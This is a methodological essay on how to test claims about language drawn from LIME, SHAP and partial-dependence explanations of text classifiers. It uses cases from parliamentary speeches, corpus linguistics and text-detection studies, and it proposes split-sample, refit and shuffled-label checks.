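The first column of scores compares the full review with a version that lacks only that word, whereas SHAP and LIME also use versions that lack other words. If two methods still give different scores after sampling noise has been removed, they measure different quantities. A researcher has to decide which quantity the claim is about before choosing a method.

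Agreement between SHAP and LIME is less informative. Both give "good" a positive score because both rely on versions of the review without "not". In the actual review, the word made the text look less positive, so a researcher who took the agreement as confirmation of a positive effect would be mistaken.

In the planted-token experiment, two gradient-based methods had identical precision for BERT on all nine combinations of dataset and rule, so their rankings were probably very similar. On film-review sentences, both put the single decisive token first only 29% of the time.

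Explanation methods also sometimes appear to disagree when they don't. Bastings and colleagues show a review in which "eastwood" gets the highest score from the gradient method and the lowest from LIME. The gradient method ignores direction, so its high score means only that the output is sensitive to the word. LIME's low score is a negative coefficient, so both methods would be right if "eastwood" pushed strongly against the predicted label.

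### Choosing the better newsgroup classifier

Tests with people measure whether explanations are useful. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to choose between the original newsgroup classifier and the cleaned one. The original was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%), but the cleaned one was more accurate on 1,638 web pages about atheism and Christianity (69.0% against 57.3%), so anyone who relied on the usual held-out test would have chosen the wrong classifier.

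In each condition, 100 people saw explanations for both classifiers side by side. Most chose the cleaned classifier whether the explanations came from LIME or a simpler method, but more did so with LIME. In the word-removal experiment, people largely agreed on which words were misleading. An average of 200 words were removed, and at least half of the participants had marked 174 of them.

This experiment is still one of the best arguments for explaining text classifiers, because the explanations revealed a fault that the accuracy scores did not show. But the participants had an easier task than most researchers do. They compared a faulty classifier with a repaired one, and the faulty one relied on words like "Host" that obviously have nothing to do with religion. A researcher usually has only one classifier and a list of plausible words.

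### Predicting what the classifier will do

Hase and Bansal (2020) set a harder task in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. If an explanation helps people understand a classifier, it should help them predict its output. In one version of the test, participants studied examples and then predicted the output for new ones. In another, they saw a text and its output, and predicted the output for an edited version. They did each version first without explanations and then with them. Half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so guessing the true label didn't help.

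For film-review sentences, participants were right about 63% of the time without explanations. LIME raised this by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +11. For a table of personal data used to predict income, LIME raised accuracy by 11 points, with an interval from 2 to 20. The study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit for text, but the result shows that a benefit can't be assumed.

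Participants gave LIME the highest average rating of the five methods for text, 4.8 out of 7. But Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better with explanations they rated highly. Asking readers whether an explanation is helpful is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them predict.

One of their examples shows a limit of the test. The classifier labelled a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, and LIME gave all five listed words tiny coefficients. An edit then replaced three of those words, with "human" becoming "devoid", and the label changed to negative. LIME's explanation did not indicate that this could happen, but it measured the effect of removing words from the original sentence, so it could not have measured the effect of adding "devoid".

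### Replacing the participants with models

Studies with people are slow, so some newer work uses a model as the participant. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains a second model, with the same architecture as the first, to predict the first model's outputs with the help of explanations. The score is

simulatability = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

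where accuracy means agreement with the first model's outputs, not with the true labels.

This makes it practical to test thousands of texts, but the second model receives explanations of the same texts whose outputs it has to predict. Hase and Bansal deliberately left such explanations out of their test on new examples, because an explanation can give away the answer. If every LIME list for a left-wing prediction contains mostly positive coefficients for "left", the second model can learn to predict the label from the signs without learning which words matter.

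*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that large language models used as stand-ins can bypass the explanation. A capable model can classify the text itself, and it will usually match an accurate classifier. One way to check for this is to give the model an explanation that belongs to a different text. If its predictions are just as good, it wasn't using the explanation.

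## Explanations used as evidence about language: research cases

A researcher who uses a faithful explanation to support a claim about how people speak or write has to rule out other reasons why certain words and labels occur together in the corpus. Published studies vary widely in how thoroughly they do this.

### Two Swedish parties

Saynova and colleagues studied which words let a classifier tell the Social Democrats from the Moderates, the largest parties of the left and right in their data. They used speeches from the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, between 1993 and 2018, dropping those under 50 words, masking most references to parties and politicians, and balancing the two sides. This left about 108,000 speeches for training, 12,000 for testing and 2,000 for explanation.

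A fine-tuned Swedish BERT labelled 78.4% of the test speeches correctly. A logistic regression on single words reached 76.9%, and adding phrases of two or three words didn't improve it. Two human readers each labelled 100 speeches and got 58% and 56% right, little better than chance.

The team ran LIME on BERT's predictions, kept the ten strongest words for each speech, and used the signs of the coefficients to sort the words into one list per party. (Their description of the method restricts this to correctly classified speeches, but the results refer to all 2,000.)

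They then ranked the words in each list in two ways. The first ranking used each word's total LIME score divided by the number of times the word occurs in the 2,000 speeches. The second used word embeddings instead of LIME scores. Embeddings represent each word's typical contexts as a list of numbers, and the words were ranked along the direction in which their embeddings differ most. That direction turned out to run from political terms to everyday ones.

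| Party | Top five by LIME score | Top five by embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Moderates | left-wing government, poverty alleviation, benefits dependency, of peace, able to work | expenditure area, the budget bill, employment tax credit, unemployment insurance, tax increases |
| Social Democrats | the deliberation, moderate-led, KD (the Christian Democrats), the tax cuts, the bourgeois parties | the budget bill, labour market policy, a name for the Moderates, youth unemployment, tax cuts |

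Taxes and employment are prominent, and Saynova and colleagues point out that these issues make up the main left–right dimension in Swedish politics. This is encouraging, but the embedding column is weak evidence. A word makes a list if it reaches LIME's top ten for at least one speech and occurs in at least three. Its rank then depends on how political it is, not on how much it affected the classifier. "The budget bill" would probably rank near the top of any list of words from parliamentary debates sorted this way.

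That may be why it ranks second for the Moderates and first for the Social Democrats. Saynova and colleagues suggest that the two parties mention the bill in different contexts, which single-word scores can't show. They could be right, but noisy coefficients could also put a word on both lists.

Ordering words by LIME score has its own bias, because dividing by the number of occurrences moves common words down the list. This is mostly why the Moderates' list ends with "as" and two forms of "one".

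The political words also matter less often than the table suggests. Saynova and colleagues checked whether the ten words in each explanation leaned towards political or everyday vocabulary. Only 211 of the 2,000 explanations leaned political. The classifier labelled 88.2% of those speeches correctly and 79.0% of the rest, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Speeches with policy vocabulary seem easier to classify. But the other 1,789 explanations leaned towards everyday words, so a list headed by tax and employment terms describes a small part of what the classifier does.

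LIME may overstate how much a transformer relies on common words, because removing every "is" from a long speech disrupts the text more than removing a single "unemployment".

### Does the list look right?

Saynova and colleagues first checked face validity, that is, whether the words look appropriate for each party. They acknowledge that this judgement depends on the researcher's own assumptions, and their two human readers' results show how serious that problem is.

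The readers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If both used the two labels about equally often, they gave the same label to roughly 70 of the 100 speeches. Given their accuracies, both must have mislabelled roughly 28 of those 70. They apparently shared an often mistaken idea of how each party sounds, and a word list that matches such an idea will look right to readers who share it even if the list is wrong.

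Explanations may also mislead experts. In *Interpretable Instance-Based Text Classification for Social Science Research Projects*, Löfström, Löfström and Johansson (2018) showed explanations of a random forest's labels for Swedish news articles to three senior media researchers and three media-house staff. The explanation method deleted one word at a time. Some responses indicated that an explanation could persuade an expert that a wrong label was correct. Six people are too few to show how common this is, but the three researchers knew this kind of material from their own research.

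The Swedish team's second check was for construct validity, or whether the results measure what the researcher wants to measure. They used a keyword-in-context search, which prints the 20 words on either side of each occurrence of a term. Their two examples of "labour market policy" fit the Social Democratic Party. In both, Social Democrats call for a new or better policy, and one also asks for more spending on training.

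Reading the extracts is a good habit, and it would have caught the problem with "united" in the Slovenian study. But the reader already knows which party each extract comes from. A stricter version would mix extracts from both parties, hide the labels and ask readers to sort them. If Moderates also use the term to call for more training, it distinguishes the parties at most by how often they use it.

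### Party or speaker?

Saynova and colleagues warn that the patterns in everyday words may come from a few frequent speakers. They describe splitting speeches rather than speakers into training and test sets, so the same member can appear in both.

If accuracy stayed near 78% when the classifier was tested on speakers who were not in its training data, it would have learned something that members of a party share. If accuracy fell to 65%, much of its success would have come from recognising individual speakers.

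In related work, *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) tested detectors of depression in recorded speech and found substantially lower accuracy on unseen speakers than on speakers who were also in the training data. When a model could barely identify the speaker, its accuracy at detecting depression was only 62–67%. Voices identify people more directly than transcripts do, so the drop in accuracy may be smaller for parliamentary speeches.

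A speaker split wouldn't by itself keep one speaker's phrases out of the word list. If a party leader gives 500 of the training speeches, the classifier will still learn the leader's favourite phrases, and LIME will highlight them when another member uses them. *Multilingual Power and Ideology Identification in the Parliament* (2024) describes a dataset of speeches from several parliaments. Most members in its source data speak rarely, while a small number, such as party leaders, give most of the speeches, so the dataset keeps at most 20 speeches per speaker.

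### Party or government?

A classifier can also work well on unseen members of parliament without learning anything about ideology. Hirst, Riabinin and Graham (2010), in *Party status as a confound in the automatic classification of political speech*, merged everything each Canadian member said into one document, so no speaker was in both the training and the test data. They trained a linear bag-of-words classifier to tell liberals from conservatives in the parliament of 1997–2000. On the English record of question period, it classified 96.9% of members correctly, compared with 65.5% for always answering "liberal".

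The classifier's strongest words were not very ideological. For liberals, they were "hon" (as in "the hon. member"), "member" and "we". For conservatives, they were "prime" (as in "Prime Minister") and "why". The Liberal Party was in government and answered the questions, while the conservatives were in opposition and asked them.

Hirst and his co-authors then repeated the analysis on the parliament of 2006–2008, when the Conservatives governed. Accuracy was again high, at 88.3%, but several words now indicated the opposite party. "We", "bloc" and "québécois" indicated a conservative, and "prime" indicated a liberal. When they trained the classifier on one parliament and tested it on the other, it performed much worse.

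New topics could explain some of the collapse, since "Kyoto" and "greenhouse" were among the top words only in the later parliament, but they don't explain why "we" and "prime" changed sides. Hirst and his co-authors concluded that the language of attack and defence overwhelmed any sensitivity to ideology.

The lists came from the coefficients of a linear model, so sampling noise didn't affect them. A list from either parliament would have been faithful to its classifier and would probably have changed little after retraining. Only a corpus in which the parties had swapped roles could reveal the problem.

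Some of the top Swedish words look similar. "Left-wing government" marks the Moderates, and "moderate-led" and "the bourgeois parties" mark the Social Democrats, so each party is partly recognisable by what it calls its opponents. Each party governed for part of 1993–2018. Researchers could therefore train the classifier on years when one was in power, test it on years when the other was, and see which words still indicate the same party.

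The same confusion may affect a finding about Austria. Sulollari and colleagues trained BERT to predict party from parliamentary speeches given from 1996 to 2018, with no speaker in both the training and test data, and averaged the predictions for each member. When they excluded the tenth of members with the fewest speeches, the averaged prediction matched the member's party 88.6% of the time. The model classified nineteen social democrats as members of the conservative ÖVP. Most of them were ministers in a coalition of the two parties or had entered parliament during one. From these errors, Sulollari and colleagues conclude that parties that govern together become more similar in how they speak.

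But the ÖVP was in government for the whole period. The training data contained no ÖVP speeches from opposition, so the classifier could not separate conservative language from the language of governing. A social democratic minister may have been classified as ÖVP for sounding like a minister. Comparing ministers with backbenchers from the same party and years would help distinguish the two. The researchers got no meaningful insights from SHAP or a gradient-based method.

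Looking up the misclassified members one by one was more productive. Three had the wrong party label in the data, and one social democrat misclassified as a Green had stood for the Greens at an earlier election. The researchers could confirm these findings about individuals from other records.

### Coded features in corpus linguistics

Corpus linguists also discuss PD and ICE plots, but their models don't receive raw text. A linguist finds every instance of a construction and codes its properties, such as whether a noun refers to a person. The model then predicts the writer's choice from those properties. Each property is a column in a table, which avoids many of the difficulties of editing a text.

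Sönning and Grafmiller (2023), in *Seeing the wood for the trees*, studied the choice between phrasings such as "the city's mayor" and "the mayor of the city". They fitted a random forest of 500 trees to 5,098 examples from two matched collections of American writing, from the 1960s and the 1990s. The main model used nine coded features, including the genre, the decade, and whether the possessor ("city" here) was animate, collective or inanimate.

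To interpret the forest, they used predictive margins, which are closely related to PD curves. A PD curve weights every example in the corpus equally, while predictive margins start from a grid of all combinations of features, and the researcher decides how much each combination counts.

The choice can matter. The table shows the probability that a smaller model with three features predicts for the "city's mayor" form in academic writing, where 78% of possessors are common nouns and 22% are proper nouns.

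| Possessor | Common noun | Proper noun | Average, equal weights | Average, 78% and 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animate | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Inanimate | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The difference between animate and inanimate possessors is 0.57 with equal weights and 0.50 with the weights from the corpus.

Sönning and Grafmiller suggest using observed frequencies for features that arise naturally in language, such as noun type, and equal weights for features that the corpus designers controlled, such as genre. General non-fiction supplies about 40% of the genitives in their data, partly because the designers included so much of it, and a PD curve gives it that same weight.

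Researchers could apply the same idea to a text classifier by averaging a word's ICE curves within each member of parliament and then across members, so that each member has equal weight however often they speak. They could also report a separate curve for each party or year. Readers would then know which mixture of documents each curve describes, although the curve would still not be correct for every purpose.

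Any average can still mislead when features interact. In the smaller model, the predicted probability for inanimate possessors averaged 0.18 overall, but it was 0.46 in newspapers and between 0.07 and 0.14 in the other four genres.

The study's main claim about language is that the "city's mayor" form became more common. With other features held constant, the forest's predicted probability of this form is 0.36 for the 1960s and 0.41 for the 1990s. The middle 90% of the trees' predictions ranged from 0.32 to 0.38 for the 1960s and from 0.39 to 0.44 for the 1990s.

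Sönning and Grafmiller then compared the decades within 1,250 combinations of the other features and found an increase in 83% of them and a decrease in 11%. This is weaker support than it seems, because 5,098 examples provide only about four per combination, so the forest bases most of these predictions on similar cases elsewhere in the data. If it had learned a general increase, it would predict one in nearly every combination.

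The intervals are also probably too narrow. Each text contributed several genitives, and nouns such as "president" recur, so the examples aren't independent. The authors acknowledge that their model ignores this dependence. The increase may well be real, but the number of texts matters more than the number of genitives for judging it.

In *Detecting interactions with random forests*, Strobl, Rothacher and colleagues (2024) recommend colouring ICE curves by a second feature, as Goldstein and colleagues do, but warn that such a plot can still miss an interaction among three features. Corpus linguists often have only a few features with a few values each, so they can plot the predictions for every combination, which is impossible with a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

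Strobl and colleagues also tested a shortcut that several linguistic studies had used. These studies add a combined feature for each pair of features, such as gender and decade, and take a high importance score as evidence that the two interact. Strobl and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 500 cases in which three features affected the outcome and no two of them interacted. The combined features made from those three still got high scores. In a second simulation, pairs that did not interact outranked two of the three pairs that did.

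A similar mistake is possible with text classifiers that use phrases as features. "Illegal migrant" may rank high only because "illegal" does, so the phrase's rank is not evidence that the two words have a special effect together.

They also advise refitting the forest with another seed and adding trees if the importance scores change noticeably. This tests whether the forest is large enough, but not whether another corpus would give the same ranking.

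### The style of machines

Researchers have trained classifiers to separate human from machine writing and used explanations of those classifiers to describe how machines write. *Leveraging Explainable AI for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) applies LIME to a random forest that distinguishes human texts from those of five chatbots, and lists ten words for each source. It interprets the human list as being about everyday activities and the list for the chatbot Perplexity as being about efficiency. "Ensure" and "usage" appear on several lists.

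A reader can't tell from LIME's highlighted words alone whether they reflect style or subject matter. In *Classifying human vs. AI text with machine learning and explainable transformer models*, LIME highlights "honestly", "never", "intrigued" and "corsetry" as signs that a person wrote a text. "Honestly" could be a habit of human writers, but "corsetry" presumably reflects the text's subject. For a text by GPT, LIME highlights words like "and", "of" and "to", which appear in almost every text.

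The obvious test is to change the subject matter and the chatbot. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) did this with groups of coded features instead of individual words. It removed one group at a time and measured how well the classifier worked, including on combinations of text type and chatbot that were new to it. In one set of tests, removing word-form features raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 2.9 points. A classifier that used only lexical richness (vocabulary variety) scored 89.4%, well above the one that used all the features.

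The usefulness of every feature except lexical richness depended strongly on the text type and the chatbot. A list of telltale words from one corpus is therefore likely to apply mainly to that corpus and those chatbots, and it will quickly become outdated as companies replace their models. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely used explanations to check whether a detector recognises authorship or only the style of one corpus.

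Some newer studies do keep writers separate between training and test data. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) classified reviews written by people and by six language models, and kept all the texts associated with an author in the same cross-validation fold. The classifier still recognised more than 95% of the human reviews. The study then used SHAP to list 20 words and phrases for each source. Because of the split, these are less likely to be the quirks of a few reviewers, but they could still be specific to reviews.

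### Symptoms, lies and news

*MentalRoBERTa-Caps* uses LIME to examine a classifier of posts about mental health. It reports that correct predictions often relied on expressions such as "kill myself" or "episode", while errors occurred when the classifier relied on irrelevant words such as "Disneyland". This is plausible, but anyone who reads the explanations knows which predictions were wrong and can look for a word that seems to explain the error. Testing the claim would require counting how often irrelevant words also rank high in correct predictions.

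*Holistix* (2025) systematically compares LIME's output with passages that annotators marked in texts about wellness. This comparison measures plausibility but not faithfulness.

One of the labels in *MentalRoBERTa-Caps*, "SuicideWatch", is also the name of a Reddit forum. A label taken from a forum shows where someone posted, not what condition they have. In *Understanding mental health discourse on Reddit with transformers and explainability*, Sanchez Rodriguez, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) describe their models as classifiers of how well a post fits a forum and say that the models are not diagnostic tools. Explanations of such models can support claims about what people discuss in each forum, but a claim about how depressed people write would need a measure of depression.

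*A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* used random forests to predict people's symptom scores from how often they used different categories of words. "Positive tone" was the most important category for depressive symptoms according to SHAP, and the study also plots how stable the features were. But the forests explained only 8% of the variation in depressive symptoms and 3% in anxiety, so even a perfectly stable ranking would apply to only a small part of the differences in people's symptoms.

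In research on deception, results can depend heavily on the source of the texts. *Leveraging natural language processing, machine learning, and a knowledge-grounded language model* trained classifiers to separate truthful from deceptive answers. The classifiers did extremely well on large synthetic datasets, but much worse on spontaneous answers given when the stakes were high. In the spontaneous answers, only two of the many linguistic features examined, cardinal numbers and particles, seemed to differ between lies and truth. Neither difference remained significant after correction for the number of features tested.

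The real sample was small, so subtle markers of lying could still exist. If someone had explained the classifier on the synthetic data and published its top words as signs of deception, the list could have been faithful to the classifier and stable across seeds, and the classifier's high accuracy would have made the list convincing. But the list would have described how the synthetic texts differed, which may have little to do with how people lie.

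*An algorithmic system for arabic fake news detection using neural networks* draws a more cautious conclusion. LIME showed that "announced", "December" and "2025" pushed articles towards the label "real". The dates probably reflect when the genuine articles were collected. The study describes such patterns as "dataset-dependent tendencies" rather than rules of language, and the LIME results can support little more than that.

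### When the checks go against LIME

Few applied studies test LIME's output before interpreting it, but *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) did. It fine-tuned ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, to predict from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient's stay was short or long. In 20 summaries, it then deleted the words that LIME ranked highest and measured how the classifier's confidence changed. It also counted the top-ranked words in a sample of 20 summaries.

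Stop words and other function words often dominated the explanations, though twenty summaries are too few to estimate precisely how often. The classifier may really use these words, for instance because long stays produce longer and more complicated sentences. LIME may also be measuring how the classifier's output changes when deleting words makes the text ungrammatical, as SHAP seemed to do with film reviews. Replacing the function words with other function words, instead of deleting them, would help distinguish these two causes.

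Either way, a medical researcher who picked out the clinical terms from these explanations would get a sensible list that left out much of what LIME had found. The Swedish method similarly moves everyday words to the bottom of the list. Saynova and colleagues have a good reason for this, since a social scientist can do more with "tax cuts" than with "also". But anyone who filters a list this way should report how much of the total LIME score the remaining words account for.

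## Intervals, baselines and fresh data: testing a claim drawn from an explanation

Researchers can report an explanation with a margin of error. Statisticians have worked out most of the method for PD curves, and some of it carries over to LIME. But an interval covers only some of the ways an explanation can be wrong, so a claim about language also needs tests on other data.

### Three sources of error in a PD curve

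*Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023) defines the true PD curve as the PD curve of the true relationship between features and labels. For party labels, this relationship is the probability p(v, r) that a speech with v occurrences of a word and other content r comes from the left. The true curve is the average of p over r. Nobody knows p, but the definition lets us describe how an estimated curve can differ from the true one.

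Bias is the gap between the true curve and the average curve of many classifiers trained in the same way on fresh samples. Variance across refits is the spread of the individual classifiers' curves around that average. Sampling error arises because the researcher averages over a limited number of documents. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, proved that the three add up at each point of the curve:

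expected squared error = bias² + variance across refits + sampling error

The sampling error equals the variance of the ICE curves at that point divided by the number of documents, n. A researcher with one classifier can estimate it and draw an interval:

PD(v) ± t × √( Σᵢ (ICEᵢ(v) − PD(v))² / (n(n − 1)) )

where t is about 2 for a 95% interval. This interval leaves out the variance across refits, which comes from the choice of training documents and, as Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021) noted in an earlier version of the article, from random starting weights.

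To include that variance, the researcher trains m classifiers on different samples of the documents, computes a curve for each on the documents left out, and averages the curves. If s² is the variance of the m curves at v, the interval is

average PD(v) ± t × √( (1/m + c) × s² )

The correction c is the number of documents left out of each training sample divided by the number in it. Without c, the interval's width would shrink towards zero as the researcher trained more classifiers, even though they all learn from the same corpus.

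In an invented example, a researcher adds "refugee" to 2,000 speeches, which raises the probability one classifier assigns to "left" by 0.060 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across speeches. The researcher then trains 15 classifiers, each on a random 63.2% of the speeches. Their average effects have a mean of 0.035 and a standard deviation of 0.030.

| Method (invented numbers) | Estimate | 95% interval |
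|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 0.060 | 0.051 to 0.069 |
| 15 classifiers, no correction | 0.035 | 0.018 to 0.052 |
| 15 classifiers, c = 0.58 | 0.035 | −0.017 to 0.087 |

The interval from one classifier is narrow because 2,000 speeches are enough to measure that classifier's effect precisely. But a classifier trained on another sample could easily have had an effect near zero, and only the last interval is wide enough to reflect this.

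Molnar and colleagues tested the correction on simulated tables of numbers, using linear models, decision trees and random forests. Their 95% intervals for PD curves contained the value of the average curve over refits only 33–59% of the time without the correction, and 80–98% of the time with it. They recommend about 15 refits, because with many more the intervals become too narrow again. Since the test compared the intervals with the average curve rather than the true one, even a corrected interval does not measure bias. Bias can come from ordinary choices such as penalising large coefficients, and they call it difficult to test.

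The simulations also assumed independent cases, so they don't show how well the correction works when each refit samples members of parliament instead of single speeches, which is how this kind of corpus should be sampled.

Refitting the model can matter far more than the number of documents. In one simulation by Heiß and colleagues, boosted trees overfitted 1,250 cases, and sampling error made up about 3% of the total variance when the curve was drawn from the training data. Averaging the curves from five-fold cross-validation nearly halved the total variance. They also found that drawing curves from training data added negligible bias, which would let researchers with small corpora use all their documents. However, their data had at most seven features, and a transformer that has memorised its training speeches may behave differently.

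### What carries over to averaged LIME coefficients

The refit formula uses only one number from each classifier, so a researcher can replace PD(v) with a word's LIME coefficient averaged over a random sample of speeches. The variance s² then includes LIME's sampling noise as well as the effect of retraining. Averaging LIME scores requires a coefficient for every word, not just the ten that LIME returns by default.

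Molnar and colleagues didn't test their intervals on LIME, so their coverage figures don't carry over to it. A PD curve has a true counterpart when somebody could have given the edited speeches. LIME's coefficients, however, depend on the classifier's output for speeches missing half their vocabulary, and there is no true probability that such a text comes from the left. An interval for an averaged LIME coefficient can therefore show what classifiers trained this way tend to do, but it doesn't estimate a true value outside those classifiers.

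Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez (2021) made the nearest published attempt in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*. They trained five networks on film reviews, fitted LIME 100 times to a single review, and measured how well the resulting rankings agreed. Their description suggests that they took the output for each altered version of a text from a randomly chosen network. If so, every fit blends the five networks, and with enough versions the rankings would agree even if the networks didn't. Explaining each network separately avoids this problem.

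### When a classifier says something about the world

In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about the world. An auditor may want to know how a classifier reacts to impossible texts, but a scientist needs a property of the model that corresponds to something outside it. They propose starting from the scientific question, expressing it as a formula, and asking whether the best possible predictor could answer it. If it could, a good classifier can give an approximate answer, whose error the researcher then has to estimate.

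A researcher might ask, "How likely is a speech that mentions refugees to come from the left?" The best possible predictor gives the true probability for every speech, so averaging its output over the speeches that contain the word answers the question. Apley's warning against this method, the marginal plot, doesn't apply here because the question isn't about the word's separate effect.

Accuracy matters because an inaccurate classifier may be far from the best possible predictor. For a PD curve, the probabilities have to be right as well as the labels. A classifier that outputs 0.99 whenever the true probability is 0.7 can label every speech as well as possible and still give a badly wrong curve. Low accuracy doesn't always mean the classifier is poor, though, since many speeches may contain little evidence of the speaker's party.

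The documents must also represent the population in the claim. Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate this with a network that predicts Portuguese students' maths grades from their language grades and other attributes. On the 20-point scale, the estimated relationship was fairly certain for language grades between 8 and 17 and very uncertain outside that range, where there were few students. A text researcher faces the same uncertainty with a word that only six members use.

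They also advise against interpreting a model when the researcher can calculate the same quantity more reliably another way. This applies to much of the research on party language. Every speaker's party is already known, so a researcher can answer the question about refugees by counting speeches. A classifier is more useful when labels are expensive, or when the question is what a word adds once the rest of the speech is known.

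### Choosing words on one half and testing them on the other

If 5,000 words in a corpus have nothing to do with party, about 250 of them will still differ between the parties at the 5% level. If an explanation method picks 20 of those 250, testing them on the same corpus will seem to confirm all 20. In fresh speeches, only about one of the 20 would differ at that level.

Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, recommend dividing the documents at random before looking at any of them. Researchers can try any number of models and word lists on one part, then fix their choices and test them once on the other. Until then, they must not use the second part, even for preliminary steps such as cleaning the text. Egami and colleagues suggest an equal split by default, with more documents for exploration if the patterns are complicated and more for testing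 if the effects are small. They also warn that reading the texts isn't enough to guard against chance patterns, because people easily find justifications for them.

The same rule applies when a language model proposes the patterns. In *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025) use a language model to suggest differences between two groups of documents, then require both separate documents and human labels to confirm those differences.

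To test a claim about the classifier, the researcher should edit the word in new speeches from the second half and measure the effect. If the claim is about language, the researcher should instead measure how often each side uses the word in that half, which doesn't involve the classifier.

As with training and test data, all of a member's speeches belong in the same half, because otherwise a phrase that only one member favours can appear in both halves and pass the test. Splitting by source, such as two newspapers, tests whether a word reflects one outlet's house style. Splitting by period tests whether it reflects the topics of a few years. For party language, the most useful split is often between years when a party governed and years when it didn't, because many of the words in Hirst and colleagues' Canadian study switched from marking one party to marking the other.

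### Shuffled labels and simpler models

Another way to judge a coefficient is to see how large it gets when there is nothing to find. The researcher assigns the party labels at random, retrains the classifier, runs the same explanation method, and records the highest score that any word reaches. After B such runs, the p-value for a word in the real analysis is

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs whose highest score is at least as large) / (1 + B)

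With 99 runs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. Molnar and colleagues mention a test of this kind, by Altmann and others, for feature importance in random forests.

Each member should get one random label for all of their speeches. If the researcher shuffled labels speech by speech, the classifier could no longer benefit from recognising speakers, and the coefficients obtained with the real labels would exceed the baseline too easily. Differences in the classifiers' confidence can also distort the comparison. A transformer trained on random labels may return about 0.5 for every new speech, which makes all its coefficients tiny. Dividing the coefficients by the standard deviation of the classifier's outputs reduces this problem.

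At eight minutes per model, as in the Belgian study, 99 fine-tuning runs would take about 13 hours, plus the time for the explanations. These runs protect only against noise, so a quirk of the corpus, such as "Posting" in the newsgroup example, would still pass the test.

Researchers can also check an explanation against a simple model, which takes less computation. In Molnar and colleagues' example of predicting heart disease, a random forest had an average squared error of 0.125 and logistic regression 0.130. The Swedish BERT was only 1.5 points more accurate than a logistic regression on single words. When the gap is this small, the researcher can read the simple model's coefficients without LIME's noise and refit it hundreds of times in minutes. A word that appears only in the transformer's explanation may be an artefact of deleting words, or it may depend on context that the simple model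 can't use. The researcher should name that context and test it. Freiesleben and colleagues are right that a readable but inaccurate model doesn't solve the problem, so this check works only when the accuracies are close.

### Why a predictive word isn't a cause

A word can pass all of these tests and still affect only the classifier's output. Saying "refugee", for example, doesn't make a member left-wing. Any causal link probably runs from the member's views to the word, or from a third factor, such as a committee post, to both.

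PD curves don't justify causal claims about the words in a speech. Zhao and Hastie, in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that the PD formula is identical to back-door adjustment, Judea Pearl's formula for estimating causal effects from observational data. But the causal reading requires that the other features account for everything that influences both the word and the outcome, and that none of them results from the word. The other words in a speech meet neither condition. They don't record the speaker's intentions, and many of them are there because of the word in question.

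Shan, Foulds and Pan (2020), in *Causal Feature Selection with Dimension Reduction for Interpretable Text Classification*, try to get closer to a word's causal effect by pairing each text that contains the word with a similar text that doesn't, and comparing their labels. In one of their datasets, which consists of film reviews labelled with the reviewer's own rating, the reviewer's opinion produces both the word "excellent" and the high rating. Matching on the other words removes some of the difference in opinion between two reviewers but can't remove all of it, and changing the word afterwards wouldn't change the rating.

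Words can, however, affect readers, and an experiment can measure the effect. A researcher takes several real speeches and prepares one version of each with "refugee" and another with "migrant". Each participant reads a randomly chosen version and rates their support for the policy from 0 to 100. The estimated effect is the difference between the two average ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented but plausible figure), detecting a 3-point effect 80% of the time requires about 1,090 people per version.

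Changing one word keeps the rest of the text constant, but experiments on broader features are harder to interpret. Egami and colleagues give the example of candidate biographies that do or don't mention military service. If some of the biographies that mention service also say that the candidate was dishonourably discharged, the difference in ratings no longer measures the effect of service. Fong and Grimmer compare the assumptions these experiments need to those that rule out omitted variables in observational research.

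To find out why politicians choose their words, a researcher would have to randomise something that happens to the politicians, such as the question they answer, and compare the texts they produce. An experiment on readers doesn't explain those choices.

### The case for exploring without tests

*Text as Data and Causal Inference in Sociology* (2026) observes that much social-science work with texts is descriptive. Researchers who do such work can reasonably object that a hypothesis may come from anywhere. If they use a word list only to decide what to read next, a false lead wastes an afternoon, while a demanding test might lead them to discard a weak pattern that was worth pursuing. Egami and colleagues' own procedure allows unlimited exploration in the first half of the data.

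This argument is sound as long as somebody later tests the hypothesis on other data. With parliamentary records that may be impossible, because a researcher who has explored every speech from 2014 to 2020 has none left from those years for the test. Setting aside the speeches of some members at the start takes little effort and keeps a test possible. The argument also fails if the researcher writes in the article's abstract that the left "uses" a word, since readers will take that as a finding.

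### A study in order

Suppose a researcher has about 3,000 speeches by 150 members and wants to know which words distinguish left from right. The table lists the steps in the order the researcher should take them. If a word fails a step, the researcher can make only the claims from the steps above it.

| Step | What the researcher does | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locks away half of the members, balanced by party, and trains a transformer and a simple model on the rest | None yet |
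| 2 | Runs LIME on one speech until the coefficients settle, then deletes the word to check its effect | About that prediction |
| 3 | Measures the word's effect in a random sample of speeches by members outside the training data, and reports how often it reverses | About that classifier, on similar speeches |
| 4 | Refits 15 times on different members, computes corrected intervals, and compares the scores with shuffled labels | About classifiers trained this way on this corpus |
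| 5 | Fixes a short list of words with their expected directions, then compares how often the locked-away members of each side use them | About word use in this parliament and period |
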